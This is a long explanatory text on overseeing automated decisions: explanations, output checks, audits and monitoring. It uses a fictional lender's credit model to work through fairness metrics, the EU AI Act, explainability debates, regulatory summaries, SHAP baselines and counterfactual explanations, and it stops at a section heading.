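# Overseeing automated decisions: explanations, output checks, audits and performance monitoring

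## Automated decisions and the means of overseeing them

An automated decision is a decision about a person that a statistical model makes, or largely determines through a score or recommendation. Lenders use these models to grant or refuse credit, hospitals to rank patients by urgency, insurers to price policies, employers to sort applications, and public agencies to decide who receives a benefit. The models learn from records of past cases, so they can repeat past errors and discrimination, and many are too complex for anyone to understand by reading them. Overseeing automated decisions means finding out whether they are sound and correcting those that are not. The main methods are explanations of a model's outputs, checks on the outputs, audits, and ongoing performance monitoring.

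### From score to decision

Larkfield Credit is a fictional lender that makes consumer loans of €1,500. When someone applies, Larkfield combines her application form with her record at a credit bureau, and a model turns three of those facts into a probability that she will default. It first computes a sum:

z = −2.5 + 0.5 × (missed payments in the past two years) + 2 × (share of income that goes to debt) − 0.1 × (years in current job)

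It then converts the sum, z, into a probability, p = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)). For an applicant with two missed payments, 40% of her income going to debt and three years in her job, the sum is −2.5 + 1.0 + 0.8 − 0.3 = −1.0, which gives a default probability of about 27%.

To turn this prediction into a decision, Larkfield's managers have to choose a threshold. A loan that the borrower repays earns Larkfield €250 on average, and a default costs it €1,000. If the probability of default is p, the expected return on a loan is 250 × (1 − p) − 1,000 × p, which is positive only when p is below 20%. So Larkfield refuses everyone at 20% or above, including this applicant. If she had one missed payment on her record instead of two, her probability would have been about 18% and she would have got the loan.

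Whether a refusal was right depends on what the person would have done with the money, and a lender normally never learns that, because it sees repayment only from people it approved. Statisticians call this the problem of selective labels. Suppose that for one trial month Larkfield gets round it by lending to all 1,000 applicants and merely recording what the model would have decided. Once the loans have run their course, it has these results:

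| Predicted default probability | Average prediction | Model's decision | Applicants | Repaid | Defaulted | Observed default rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 10% | 5% | Approve | 400 | 380 | 20 | 5% |
| 10% to under 20% | 15% | Approve | 300 | 240 | 60 | 20% |
| 20% to under 40% | 30% | Refuse | 200 | 140 | 60 | 30% |
| 40% and over | 60% | Refuse | 100 | 40 | 60 | 60% |
| All | 18.5% | 700 approve, 300 refuse | 1,000 | 800 | 200 | 20% |

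The selection rate is the share of people who receive the favourable decision, here 700 of 1,000, or 70%. The model predicts defaults, so a "positive" in the statistical sense is a person who defaults. The false positive rate is the share of good borrowers whom the model would refuse, here 180 of 800, or 22.5%. The false negative rate is the share of defaulters whom it would approve, here 80 of 200, or 40%. Larkfield can lower either rate by moving the threshold, but this raises the other. If it refused everyone at 10% or above, the false negative rate would fall to 10% and the false positive rate would rise to 52.5%.

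Calibration is the agreement between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies. Larkfield's model is well calibrated in three of the four bands. In the band from 10% to 20%, it predicted that 15% of loans would default, and 20% did. That five-point difference eliminated the €18,750 profit Larkfield would have expected from those 300 loans, because the 240 repaid loans brought in €60,000 and the 60 defaults cost €60,000.

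Now suppose the applicants belong to two ethnic groups, A and B. Larkfield does not tell the model which group an applicant belongs to, but other inputs may be proxies for it, meaning that they carry information about it.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 600 | 400 |
| Model approves, loan repaid | 425 | 195 |
| Model approves, borrower defaulted | 55 | 25 |
| Model refuses, loan repaid | 75 | 105 |
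| Model refuses, borrower defaulted | 45 | 75 |
| Selection rate | 80% | 55% |
| False positive rate | 15% | 35% |
| False negative rate | 55% | 25% |

About 11% of the people the model approves default in each group, so a manager who looked only at the ordinary loan book would see no difference between the groups. Yet a good borrower in group B is more than twice as likely to be refused as a good borrower in group A. Without the trial month, Larkfield could not have worked out either error rate for either group.

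Where staff lean heavily on a system's recommendations, the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which supervises how EU institutions handle personal data, advises organisations to oversee the system as though it operated alone. Many organisations consider a decision human because an employee stands between the score and the action, but the EDPS disputes this. *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (EDPS, 2025) gives the example of Durham Constabulary, an English police force that in 2017 began to use a tool that sorted suspects into low, moderate and high risk of reoffending. Officers kept the final say over custody or rehabilitation, but in practice they frequently followed the tool. The EDPS does not claim that every recommendation is an automated decision. If Larkfield's loan officers sign whatever the model proposes, both tables stay the same.

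### What each method examines

An explanation gives the reasons for an output. It may be local, covering one case, or global, covering the model as a whole. For the applicant above, a local explanation would report that two missed payments added 1.0 to her sum and her debts 0.8, while her years in the job took off 0.3. Larkfield can read this off its formula because the formula is an interpretable model, meaning one whose whole calculation a person can follow. If Larkfield replaced it with a model that combined hundreds of inputs through thousands of branching rules, it would need a post hoc explanation, which a separate procedure computes afterwards. Douglas (2025), in *Understanding Right to Explanation and Automated Decision-Making*, stresses that such an explanation only approximates what the model did. An explanation's faithfulness is how closely it reports what drove the output.

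An output check examines the output itself, either before it takes effect or in a sample afterwards. A Larkfield employee might pull the applicant's file, find that one of the two missed payments belongs to another customer with the same name, and reverse the refusal. She doesn't need to know how the model works, but she does need an independent way to tell what the right answer was. The explanation could be fully faithful to the model and still rest on the false entry, because the model did count two missed payments.

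An audit examines the system at one point in time, against criteria set beforehand. An auditor might produce a table like the one comparing groups A and B. Whether a gap of 20 percentage points in false positive rates counts as a failure depends on the criteria. An audit is independent when the auditor answers to neither the firm that developed the model nor the firm that uses it.

Performance monitoring examines the system over time. Larkfield would compare each month's predictions with later repayments, and this month's applicants with last year's. A model can pass its audit in spring and become inaccurate by winter if a large local employer closes and three years in a job no longer predicts repayment as it did. A change in who applies, or in how applicants' characteristics relate to the outcome, is called drift.

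### Who oversees, and what they need to know

A firm's own staff are closest to its decisions. A Larkfield loan officer who reviews a refusal needs the file, the predicted probability, the threshold and the authority to overrule the model, while the analysts responsible for the model need the outcome of every loan. A regulator oversees many lenders and cannot watch each one daily, so it relies on records of how the firm built and tested the model, and on logs from which an inspector can reconstruct a decision. An outside auditor needs the underlying data, including group membership, which Larkfield may never have collected. The applicant first needs to know that a model was involved, which people do not always realise, as the EDPS points out. She also needs to know which facts about her the model used, which counted against her, and whom to ask for a review.

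Overseers can do little with what they know unless they have the power to act on it. In 2020 the exams regulator Ofqual used an algorithm to standardise British school-leavers' grades based on their schools' past results, and about 40% of students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted. According to the EDPS, Ofqual had set up an external advisory group but gave it no power to change how the algorithm was applied. When the Royal Statistical Society offered to help review the algorithm, Ofqual responded with non-disclosure agreements and limited engagement.

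The EU's AI Act of 2024 divides oversight among several parties. According to the European Commission's overview of the Act, once a system is on the market, public authorities carry out market surveillance, "deployers" (the organisations that use the system) ensure human oversight and monitoring, and "providers" (those that develop it) run their own monitoring system. Larkfield built the model it uses, so it is both a provider and a deployer.

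The Act places its heaviest duties on systems it classes as high-risk because they can seriously harm health, safety or fundamental rights. The European Commission lists credit scoring, software that sorts job applications, systems that govern access to public services, and safety components of products such as surgical robots. In the Commission's worked examples, a system that recommends to a case handler whether to grant unemployment benefit is high-risk, even though the case handler decides, and so is one that prices life insurance for an individual. A system that judges whether a health insurance claim is valid falls outside the insurance category, although a rejected claim may hurt the patient more than a higher premium. The Act exempts some narrow procedural and preparatory tasks, but according to *High-risk AI systems*, by the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, the exemptions never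 cover a system that profiles people. Larkfield's model is high-risk under any reading of the Act.

Providers of high-risk systems must manage risks, control the quality of their data, keep logs and documentation, make human oversight possible and reach an adequate level of accuracy. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed these duties because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include lending, hiring, life and health insurance and public benefits. For AI in products under the EU safety laws listed in Annex I, they will apply from 2 August 2028. A system already in use before the relevant date comes under the duties only if its design changes significantly afterwards, but systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. Larkfield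 could therefore stay exempt for years by leaving its model's design unchanged, which is an awkward incentive because drift can make an old model worse.

The same regulation lets both providers and deployers process sensitive data such as ethnicity, in exceptional cases and under strict safeguards, when they cannot otherwise detect and correct bias. This eases one of the auditor's difficulties, because nobody can draw up the table of groups A and B without such data.

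### How explanation became the leading demand

European law had dealt with automated decisions for two decades before the public took much notice. A 1995 directive restricted significant decisions based solely on automated processing and entitled people to "knowledge of the logic involved". *Enslaving the Algorithm* (Edwards and Veale, 2018) recounts that even lawyers paid these provisions little attention and hardly anyone litigated them. The EU adopted the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) in 2016, while journalists and researchers were exposing discrimination by opaque models. The press reported that Europeans had gained a "right to an explanation" of algorithms.

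The GDPR, as adopted, did not clearly give people a right to an explanation of an automated decision. Article 22 lets a person object to a solely automated decision that has legal or similarly significant effects. Its binding safeguards are human intervention, a chance to put one's view, and a chance to contest the decision. The right "to obtain an explanation of the decision reached" appears only in Recital 71, and lawyers usually treat recitals as non-binding aids to interpretation. Article 15 separately entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved", but scholars disagreed over whether this meant a general description of the model or the reasons for one person's result.

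The idea still caught on because explanations seem to solve several problems at once. Edwards and Veale describe a refused loan applicant who cannot tell whether the lender entered her data wrongly or what she could do to be accepted next time, and who cannot prove that the system discriminates against her. An explanation would solve most of these problems for Larkfield's applicant. She would see the second missed payment, know it was not hers, and know that correcting it would get her the loan. But if she belongs to group B, she would not learn from her explanation that the lender refuses 35% of good borrowers in her group and 15% of those in the other. Edwards and Veale likewise argue that bias may become apparent only across everyone a system has scored, and that individual challenges never bring all those cases together.

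Edwards and Veale also had practical objections to a right to an explanation. A right that each person must exercise individually puts the burden on those with the least time and expertise, and the existing right to see one's own data had mostly served journalists and insiders. An explanation also arrives after the harm. They feared a "transparency fallacy", in which the right gives the illusion of a remedy without improving conditions, much as consent to privacy policies had become a formality. They wanted to keep the right but pay more attention to impact assessments before deployment, judicial review, repositories of models that outsiders can study, and agencies that act on users' behalf.

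Andrew Selbst and Solon Barocas reached a related conclusion in *The Intuitive Appeal of Explainable Machines* (2018). They separated two complaints that the debate had conflated: that people cannot read a model's rules, and that the rules make no intuitive sense even when people can read them. Describing the model answers only the first complaint. They argued that judging whether the rules are defensible requires knowing how the developers arrived at them. Larkfield's formula is entirely legible, but it does not show why the managers counted a default as costing four times what a repaid loan earns, or why they chose to predict default. An overseer who wants to question those choices needs the firm's records of how it made them.

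## Deciding how far to rely on explanations

Some of the sharpest criticism of explanations comes from medicine. Suppose a model reads a chest X-ray and gives a 90% probability of pneumonia, and the software colours the part of the image that most influenced the result. The doctor has to decide whether to prescribe antibiotics. Can she use the coloured area to judge whether the model is right about this patient?

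Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021), in *The False Hope of Current Approaches to Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Health Care*, think she can't. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Before she relies on an output, a doctor needs evidence that it is correct for the patient in front of her.
2. A post hoc explanation is at best an approximate account of what influenced the output.
3. Correct and incorrect outputs can come with equally plausible accounts.
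4. So a post hoc explanation cannot vouch for a single decision. Hospitals should rely on validation instead, which means testing the model's accuracy on patients it has not seen before, including patients at other hospitals.

The X-ray example shows why they believe the third premise. If the patch covers the lower left lung, the model may have responded to the cloudiness a radiologist would look for, or to a texture the scanner left in the same place. The doctor cannot tell which, and she will be tempted to assume it was the cloudiness.

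Babic, Gerke and colleagues (2021), in *Beware Explanations from AI in Health Care*, reach a similar conclusion by examining how software produces these explanations. Typically a second, simpler model imitates the outputs of the original model, and the explanation describes the simpler one. They want regulators such as the US Food and Drug Administration to focus on whether a product is safe and effective, and to require clinical trials of more products.

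### How far validation can replace explanation

The third premise is a little too strong, because an explanation can sometimes discredit a decision even though it can't show that a decision is right. If the coloured patch falls on the hospital's label in the corner of the image, for example, the doctor has good reason to distrust the output. Ghassemi and her co-authors also accept that explanations help developers look for faults across many cases. Their conclusion is about decisions for individual patients, and I think it mostly holds.

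But validation doesn't fully show that a single decision is right either. Suppose a model is right about 900 of 1,000 patients in a trial, but only 50 of the 100 who have scars from earlier lung surgery. A doctor who relies on the 90% figure for a scarred patient is badly misled, because the model is right about only 50% of such patients. The hospital can ask for results on scarred patients, but no trial is large enough to give results for every kind of patient. Validation gives an error rate for a group, and someone still has to judge whether the patient belongs to it.

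London (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions*, argues that medicine has always used some treatments that nobody could explain. Doctors prescribed aspirin for nearly a century before anyone knew how it worked, and researchers are still unsure why lithium stabilises mood. Medicine accepts such treatments because studies show that they work, whereas theories about mechanisms have often been wrong. A hospital that insists on explanations for a model's outputs therefore sets a standard for the model that it doesn't set for drugs, and may give up accuracy for an explanation that could be wrong. London recommends that hospitals establish how accurate a model is at a defined task and use it only for that task.

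The comparison with drugs is good but incomplete. An aspirin tablet is the same in every hospital, whereas a model moved to a new hospital may be used with different scanners, record-keeping and patients. Drugs also vary in their effects, but a model has more ways to stop working without anyone changing it. This difference weakens London's analogy but does little to strengthen the case for explanations. It is a reason to validate models locally and to repeat the validation over time.

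The argument faces a bigger difficulty outside medicine. A patient and her doctor both want the right diagnosis, but Larkfield and its applicant want different things. The applicant may object to what the model counts against her even if it predicts default very well, and evidence of accuracy doesn't address that objection.

### Using models that need no explanation

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2019) agrees that post hoc explanations are unreliable but draws a different conclusion, which is that developers should build interpretable models in the first place. She argues that if an explanation matched a complex model in every case, it could replace the model. So every post hoc explanation must be wrong in some cases. If it agrees with the model for 90% of applicants, it is wrong for the other 10%, and applicants cannot know whether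 they are among them.

Her proposal depends on the claim that interpretable models need not be less accurate. She makes this claim mainly about data whose variables are meaningful in themselves, such as credit records and criminal histories. Many different models usually fit such data about equally well, so there is a fair chance that at least one of them is simple. In her best-known example, a few rules about age, sex and previous offences predicted new arrests about as accurately as COMPAS, a proprietary score that some US courts use to predict reoffending.

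Rudin suggests that nobody should use a black box for a high-stakes decision if an interpretable model performs as well. A milder rule would require firms that sell black boxes to report how accurate the interpretable alternatives are. This seems hard to object to, because it would cost little, put the work on the party with the data, and replace a general dispute about accuracy with a measurement for each use. A hospital would have a reason to keep its complex model if switching made X-ray readings much less accurate, while a lender that found no loss of accuracy would have no such reason to keep its own.

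An interpretable model still needs validation. Everyone at Larkfield can read the model's formula, but reading it would not have revealed that the model predicted too few defaults in one band. Reading the formula can help people notice an absurd rule or a wrong entry in someone's file, without relying on a separate explanation method that may misdescribe the model.

### The case for explanation

Defenders of explainable AI in health care reply to critics that explanations guard against a loss of control. They worry that if a hospital adopts models purely because they did well in trials, its doctors will follow recommendations they have no way to question, and after some years may no longer know when to depart from them. The worry is reasonable, but explanations address it only if they are faithful. An unfaithful explanation gives a doctor a false sense of control. Doctors could also gain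 control through a second test, a rule for when to ignore the model, or the authority to switch it off.

Another reply to the critics is that, even if outcomes should decide, a model's accuracy does not determine how well the model and the people who use it will perform together. Suppose a model gives a yes-or-no diagnosis for 1,000 patients and is 90% accurate, so it makes 100 errors. If a doctor overrules it 80 times and is right in 60 of those cases, she corrects 60 errors and adds 20, which leaves 60. If she overrules it 80 times at random, she will correct about 8 errors and add about 72, which leaves about 164.

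Explanations might help a doctor choose which outputs to overrule, which would count in their favour by the critics' own standard. Experiments with clinicians bear directly on whether explanations help in this way. This argument doesn't show that they do, but it gives hospitals a reason to run a different kind of validation, comparing doctors who see the model's explanations with doctors who see only its outputs.

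Vredenburgh (2022), in *The Right to Explanation*, defends explanations without claiming that they improve decisions. She argues that people dealing with institutions they can't easily avoid, such as employers, lenders and public agencies, have an interest in what she calls informed self-advocacy. They need to know the rules in advance so that they can plan, and afterwards how the institution applied them so that they can contest mistakes and unfair treatment. If Larkfield truthfully told its applicant that it approves 77.5% of good borrowers, she couldn't use that figure to plan or to contest the decision.

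This seems to me the most serious objection to relying on validation alone, because better validation would not answer it. But it doesn't settle how far to rely on explanations. An applicant doesn't need the whole model to plan, and an inaccurate explanation may lead her to spend a year changing something that makes no difference. And if an explainable model refused many more good borrowers than an opaque one, those borrowers would have a complaint too.

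Strandburg (2019), in *Rulemaking and Inscrutable Automated Decision Tools*, considers how having to explain rules affects the people who design them. Agency staff who write a rule have to explain it to colleagues, superiors and the public, which makes them think about its purpose and notice flaws in its design. The designers of a machine-learning model choose the data and the outcome to predict, but an algorithm works out the criteria, and nobody has to defend those criteria if nobody can explain them.

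Designers of an opaque model can still explain many of their choices, including why they chose a particular outcome and particular records, so some of the discipline of having to justify a model remains. Validation can't replace that discipline, because it tests a model against the outcome the designers chose. Larkfield could predict default perfectly even if default were the wrong outcome to predict, say because borrowers usually make up the missed payments it counts as default within a month. Someone would have to ask Larkfield to justify its choice of outcome to find this out.

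### What a regulator can learn from a summary

The medical dispute assumes that everyone wants an accurate model. A lender and its regulator may want different things, and the lender knows far more about its model. Blattner, Nelson and Spiess (2021), in *Unpacking the Black Box*, analyse this as a delegation game, in which one party lets another make a choice but limits the options. The game has two steps:

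1. The regulator picks a few variables and sets requirements for how the lender's scores may vary with them.
2. The lender studies its data and chooses the model it likes best among those that meet the requirements.

The regulator sees only a linear regression of the full model's scores on her chosen variables, which is the straight-line relationship that fits the scores best. The paper calls this an explanation, but it is a global one, describing the model's scores overall, so the critics' doubts about explanations of individual medical decisions don't apply to it.

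The 2021 draft illustrates the game with a lender that knows whether each applicant has defaulted before and whether she uses a large share of her available credit. The draft uses symbols, so the numbers here are invented. Half of the applicants have a past default, 20% are heavy users of credit, and the two facts are unrelated. A score is the predicted probability of repayment, in per cent. The regulator wants accurate scores, but the lender earns high fees from heavy users and would like to score them five points too high.

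| Applicant | Share of applicants | Accurate score | Lender's preferred score | Lender's score when the regulator checks past default | Simple model that uses only past default |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No past default, light user | 40% | 90 | 90 | 89 | 88 |
| Past default, light user | 40% | 70 | 70 | 69 | 68 |
| No past default, heavy user | 10% | 80 | 85 | 84 | 88 |
| Past default, heavy user | 10% | 60 | 65 | 64 | 68 |
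| Average squared error | | 0 | 5 | 4 | 16 |

Suppose the regulator asks for the one-variable summary that explains the most variation in scores. That variable is past default, which accounts for 86% of the variation in the accurate scores. Accurate scores average 88 for people without a past default and 68 for people with one, so she requires the lender to match those averages. The lender's preferred model fails because its averages are one point too high. The model it adopts instead has the right averages but still scores heavy users five points too high relative to light users. The error falls only from 5 to 4, because the regulator checked a variable on which she and the lender never disagreed.

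If she asks for a summary by credit use, she will require an average of 80 for light users and 70 for heavy users. The lender would like heavy users to average 75, but her requirement rules that out. Its best remaining choice is the accurate model, so the error is zero. Blattner and colleagues call the first kind of summary "agnostic" and the second "targeted". They prove that the best variables to use in a summary are those that best predict the difference between the two sides' preferred models, if both sides measure losses by squared error and the summaries are linear.

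For a regulator worried about racial disparities, these are the variables that best predict an applicant's group, whether or not they predict repayment. The 2024 version adds that she should use group membership itself if she can observe it. Her summary would then compare the groups' average scores, and would look more like the table of groups A and B than like an explanation.

### When a ban on complex models pays

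A regulator could also forbid complex models and allow the lender to use only a simple one that she can read in full. This removes the conflict, because she controls everything in the model, but it discards information. In the last column of the table, the regulator gets exactly the simple model she wants, and the average squared error is 16, which is worse than with even the poorly chosen summary.

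Let L(x) be the score that the lender would like to give an applicant with characteristics x, and R(x) the score that the regulator would like. Allowing complex models and checking a summary is better for the regulator if and only if

min E[(L(x) − R(x) − b·s)²] < min E[(R(x) − c·t)²]

where E is the average over applicants, s stands for the variables in the summary and t for those in the simple model, each with an intercept, and b and c are whatever coefficients make each side smallest. The left side is the part of the disagreement that the summary misses. The right side is the part of the regulator's own preferred model that a simple model cannot reproduce. With past default on both sides, the example gives 4 < 16, so she should allow complex models. If the lender wanted to add 15 points for heavy users instead of five, the left side would rise to 36 and a ban would be better. A summary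 by credit use would still bring the left side to zero.

The result changes if the two sides agree about each person's risk but care about different populations. A company might build a test for the average patient, while the hospital that buys it has older patients. A flexible model can be right about both groups, so the two sides have no conflict. A simple model has to compromise between the groups, so the two sides conflict over whose patients count for more, even though simplicity was supposed to remove the conflict. The proof doesn't account for limited data, which in practice may leave a flexible model inaccurate for the hospital's older patients.

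The method depends on two assumptions. The first is that the regulator knows where her interests and the lender's diverge. If they diverge in more ways than her summary has numbers, she will miss some of them. The second is that she knows what the right averages are. In the example she knows that heavy users should average 70, so she, or someone she trusts, must have good data on repayment. A regulator with neither the data nor a definite suspicion gets much less from this method than the theorems imply.

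### Results from credit card data

The 2023 version applies the method to about 300,000 credit bureau files of people who had opened a credit card in 2012. The lender uses 518 variables to predict whether a borrower will default within two years. Its model, called boosted trees, adds up many small decision trees. The lender approves everyone with a predicted repayment probability of at least 85%. The regulator sees a summary with five variables. Blattner and colleagues trained the models on 80% of the files and measured the results on the rest.

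In the first test, the regulator dislikes differences in average predicted repayment between majority and minority applicants. The lender's model does not use minority status, which the researchers inferred from names and addresses.

| Model | Gap in approval rates (percentage points) | Gap in average predicted repayment (percentage points) | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lender's choice, no restriction | 4.5 | 10.1 | 0.0934 |
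| Lender's choice, agnostic summary | 0.9 | 4.6 | 0.1025 |
| Lender's choice, targeted summary | 0.0 | 4.0 | 0.1031 |
| Lender's choice among five-variable models | 1.8 | 6.2 | 0.1103 |
| Regulator's choice among five-variable models | 1.0 | 3.5 | 0.1142 |

With the targeted summary, the gap in approvals nearly disappeared, while the prediction error rose by about a tenth. The agnostic summary had already removed four-fifths of the gap, so targeting helped, but most of the reduction came from checking at all. The agnostic summary used records of late payment, while the targeted one included the average credit limit on a person's cards and whether they tended to pay them off, which are more closely related to access to credit.

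The paper's introduction understates how much simple models narrow the approval gap. It reports the reduction as 1.0 percentage points, but in the results table 1.0 is the gap that remains when the regulator picks the simple model. When the lender picks it, the remaining gap is 1.8. A ban on complex models would therefore also close well over half of the gap, so the case against a ban is largely about accuracy.

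The experiment is a weak test of Rudin's position because its simple models are linear regressions on only five variables. A linear regression on all 518 variables had an error of 0.0959, not far from the 0.0934 of the boosted trees, so most of the lost accuracy comes from the limit of five. Nobody can take in 518 coefficients, but a model could use more than five variables and still far fewer than 518. The paper reports that its results hold with ten and twenty variables, though its simple models there are still linear regressions. It doesn't try short lists of rules of the kind that Rudin compared with COMPAS. Rudin could therefore accept the experiment's finding that a crude simple model is less accurate than a well-supervised complex one.

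The data also have a selective labels problem, because everyone in the first test had already obtained a card. The approval gap is a difference in selection rates, so it doesn't show how many good borrowers in each group the lender would refuse.

In the second test, the regulator cares only about recessions, and the lender gives them a weight of 20%. The researchers added 50,000 people whose recent card applications had failed, and assumed that all of them would repay in good times and default in recessions. Each summary reduced the prediction error in recessions from 0.178 to about 0.156. Targeting made almost no difference, because much the same variables predict default in good times and in recessions.

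The paper concludes that both the lender and the regulator prefer a supervised complex model to a simple one, but for the lender this is true only if the regulator chooses the simple model. Using the lender's weighting of the reported errors, the complex model has an error of 0.130 with the agnostic summary and 0.131 with the targeted one. The simple model has an error of 0.142 if the regulator chooses it and 0.123 if the lender does. The lender might therefore prefer a ban on complex models if it could choose the simple one.

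### Judging a lender by its results

The 2021 draft argues against ignoring models and punishing lenders whose loans go bad, even though summaries can miss so much. In its trial month, Larkfield's model approved 700 people and predicted that 65 would default, but 80 did. A regulator can't tell from those figures alone whether Larkfield deliberately understated the risk or a local employer closed. If she punishes lenders for every excess default, an honest lender will protect itself by refusing risky applicants, including many who would have repaid.

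The draft also offers a formal proof that the regulator should disregard results, but the proof assumes that failing the audit carries an infinite penalty and that any model can produce any result. Every lender would then run some risk of ruin whatever it did, so none would take part. Real fines are finite, and Blattner and colleagues acknowledge in the draft that graduated penalties could make results useful.

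The 2023 version omits the proof and softens the position. It keeps the worry about confusing bad choices with bad circumstances, but only in a discussion of possible extensions. There Blattner and colleagues favour combining checks on the model before deployment with fines for bad results afterwards. They still think that fines alone would make risk-averse lenders too cautious. They also suggest that good information about results weakens the case for banning complex models, since a regulator who can catch problems later has less need to prevent them in advance.

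Two of the three returned to the question with a legal scholar in *Regulating Algorithms* (Gillis, Nelson and Spiess, 2024), which compares rules that apply before a firm trains its model, between training and deployment, and after deployment. They are most interested in the middle stage because it hardly exists when people make the decisions. A regulator can run a finished model on test cases before it is used on real applicants, but nobody can inspect all of a loan officer's future judgments on the day she is hired.

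Such inspections are expensive, since the regulator may need the training data and the skill to use them. Gillis and colleagues therefore separate the stage that a rule governs from the time when someone checks compliance. A regulator could require Larkfield's model to be reasonable given what Larkfield knew when it trained it, and inspect it only if defaults turn out unusually high. Waiting saves money but does not help the people whom a bad model refuses in the meantime. Results are also better evidence of the firm's own conduct when its applicants closely resemble the people in its training data, because bad luck is then less likely to explain them.

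## Producing an explanation of one decision and testing it

Larkfield can get the reasons for a decision directly from its formula, but a lender with a more complex model needs software to compute them. Most such software either ranks the inputs by how much they affected the decision or looks for a change that would have reversed it. An overseer can't tell from the screen whether the result accurately reflects how the model made the decision, so they need to know what the software calculated and how to test it.

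### Dividing a score among its inputs

The best-known ranking method is SHAP, short for Shapley additive explanations. In 1953 the mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed a rule for dividing a team's earnings among its members when each member's value depends on who else takes part. SHAP treats the inputs as the team. What it divides is the gap between the applicant's score and the score of a baseline, meaning the person or group with whom the software compares her. It works like this:

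1. Start with the baseline's value for every input.
2. Switch the inputs one at a time to the applicant's values, and record how far the score moves after each switch.
3. Do this for every possible order of switching.
4. Average the movements for each input. The average is that input's contribution.

In symbols, the contribution of input i is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

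Here n is the number of inputs, and the sum runs over every set S of inputs that leaves out i. v(S) is the score when the inputs in S have the applicant's values and the rest have baseline values. The fraction is the share of all orderings of the inputs in which exactly the inputs in S come before i.

Suppose a lender uses the formula Score = 2 × income − 3 × debt, with both amounts in thousands of euros. An applicant with an income of 30 and a debt of 20 scores 0. The baseline is the average applicant, who has an income of 40, a debt of 10 and a score of 50. Changing the baseline income to the applicant's lowers the score by 20 points, and changing the debt lowers it by 30, regardless of which is changed first. These contributions of −20 and −30 add up to −50, the difference between the applicant's score and the baseline score.

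The order matters when inputs interact. Suppose the lender also deducts 10 points from anyone with both an income below 35 and a debt above 15, so the applicant scores −10. If income switches first, the score falls by 20 points, then by another 40 when debt switches, because that triggers the deduction. If debt switches first, the score falls by 30 points, then by another 30 when income switches. SHAP averages the two orders, giving −25 for income and −35 for debt, which splits the deduction equally between them.

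Two inputs give four combinations to score, but 20 give more than a million, so the software usually samples combinations or uses shortcuts that suit a particular type of model. The baseline is often a few hundred real people, and v(S) is then an average over them. Mixing one person's values with another's can produce people who couldn't exist, such as a 22-year-old with a 30-year credit history, and a model's score for such a person may mean very little.

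Shapley proved that no other rule has all four of these properties: the contributions add up to the whole gap between the score and the baseline, an input that never affects the score gets zero, inputs with identical effects get equal shares, and when two models are added together, each input's contribution is the sum of its contributions in the two models. The proof takes the baseline as given, but someone at the lender has to choose it, so SHAP is less objective than the proof makes it seem.

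### One refusal with two main reasons

Go back to the formula without the deduction, and compare the same applicant with two different baselines.

| Baseline | Income | Debt | Score | Contribution of income | Contribution of debt | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average applicant | 40 | 10 | 50 | 2 × (30 − 40) = −20 | −3 × (20 − 10) = −30 | Debt |
| Average approved applicant | 60 | 8 | 96 | 2 × (30 − 60) = −60 | −3 × (20 − 8) = −36 | Income |

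The model and the applicant are the same in both comparisons. Approved applicants earn far more than the average applicant but owe only slightly less, so comparing her with them makes her income look worse. Neither result is a mistake, because one explains why she scored below a typical applicant and the other explains why she scored below a typical approved applicant.

Even an explanation read directly from a formula depends on a baseline. Larkfield's applicant had missed two payments, which added 1.0 to her sum compared with someone who had missed none, but nothing compared with someone who had also missed two.

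Official commentary on US credit rules lets lenders choose the baseline for explaining a refusal. They may compare the applicant with the average for all applicants or with the average for those who scored at or just above the pass mark, as Blattner, Stark and colleagues (2023) note in *Machine Learning Explainability & Fairness*, an evaluation of explanation software by the non-profit FinRegLab and researchers at Stanford. Suppose the pass mark is 30 and people who just reach it have an average income of 48 and an average debt of 22. Compared with them, the applicant's income contributes −36 and her debt +6. Her debt now counts in her favour, although it was the main reason for refusal when the lender compared her with the average applicant.

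An overseer can therefore learn a lot, with almost no effort, by asking the lender to explain the same decision against another baseline. If the main reason changes, the lender should be able to say which baseline it meant to use and show that it chose that baseline before seeing the results.

### Explaining a refusal by what would have reversed it

A counterfactual explanation names a change to the inputs that would have changed the decision, as in "with a higher income you would have been approved". The software alters the applicant's values, scores the altered case, and searches for the smallest alteration that gets her past the threshold. With a pass mark of 30, the applicant above has at least three ways to reach it:

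- raise her income from 30 to 45;
- cut her debt from 20 to 10;
- raise her income to 36 and cut her debt to 14.

All three statements about the model are true. Cutting her debt is the smallest change in total euros. If the software measures straight-line distance, the combined change is the smallest, at about 8.5 compared with 10 for the debt cut. If it counts how many inputs change, the two single changes tie.

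Counterfactuals have an advantage over contributions because the software has scored the altered case. They are also easier to act on. Income was the main reason for the refusal when the applicant was compared with the average approved applicant, yet approval would take either €15,000 more income or only €10,000 less debt. Someone who read the contributions as advice might well have tried to raise their income instead of reducing their debt.

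But a counterfactual can call for changes that the applicant can't make. Her count of past defaults won't fall within a year, and her income is unlikely to double, so the software needs limits on which facts can change, in which direction and how far. Changes also have side effects. If she pays off her credit card with a personal loan, the new debt could undo much of the improvement in her score. Blattner, Stark and colleagues asked companies to find feasible ways for 3,000 rejected applicants to get approved within 12 months, and gave the companies data on how much each input typically changes in a year. For complex models, the suggested changes often failed to overturn the refusal unless they were numerous or impractically large.

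Most refusals have several valid explanations, so whoever supplies one can choose a flattering one. In *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations*, Hinns, Goethals and colleagues (2026) studied whether an outside auditor could detect this. Detection was extremely limited, even with full access to the procedure, because the differences among valid counterfactuals are often larger than the effect of cherry-picking. They recommend relying less on detection and more on fixed, reproducible procedures. Before explaining its first refusal, a lender would therefore record how it measures the size of a change and how it breaks ties.

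### Colouring an image

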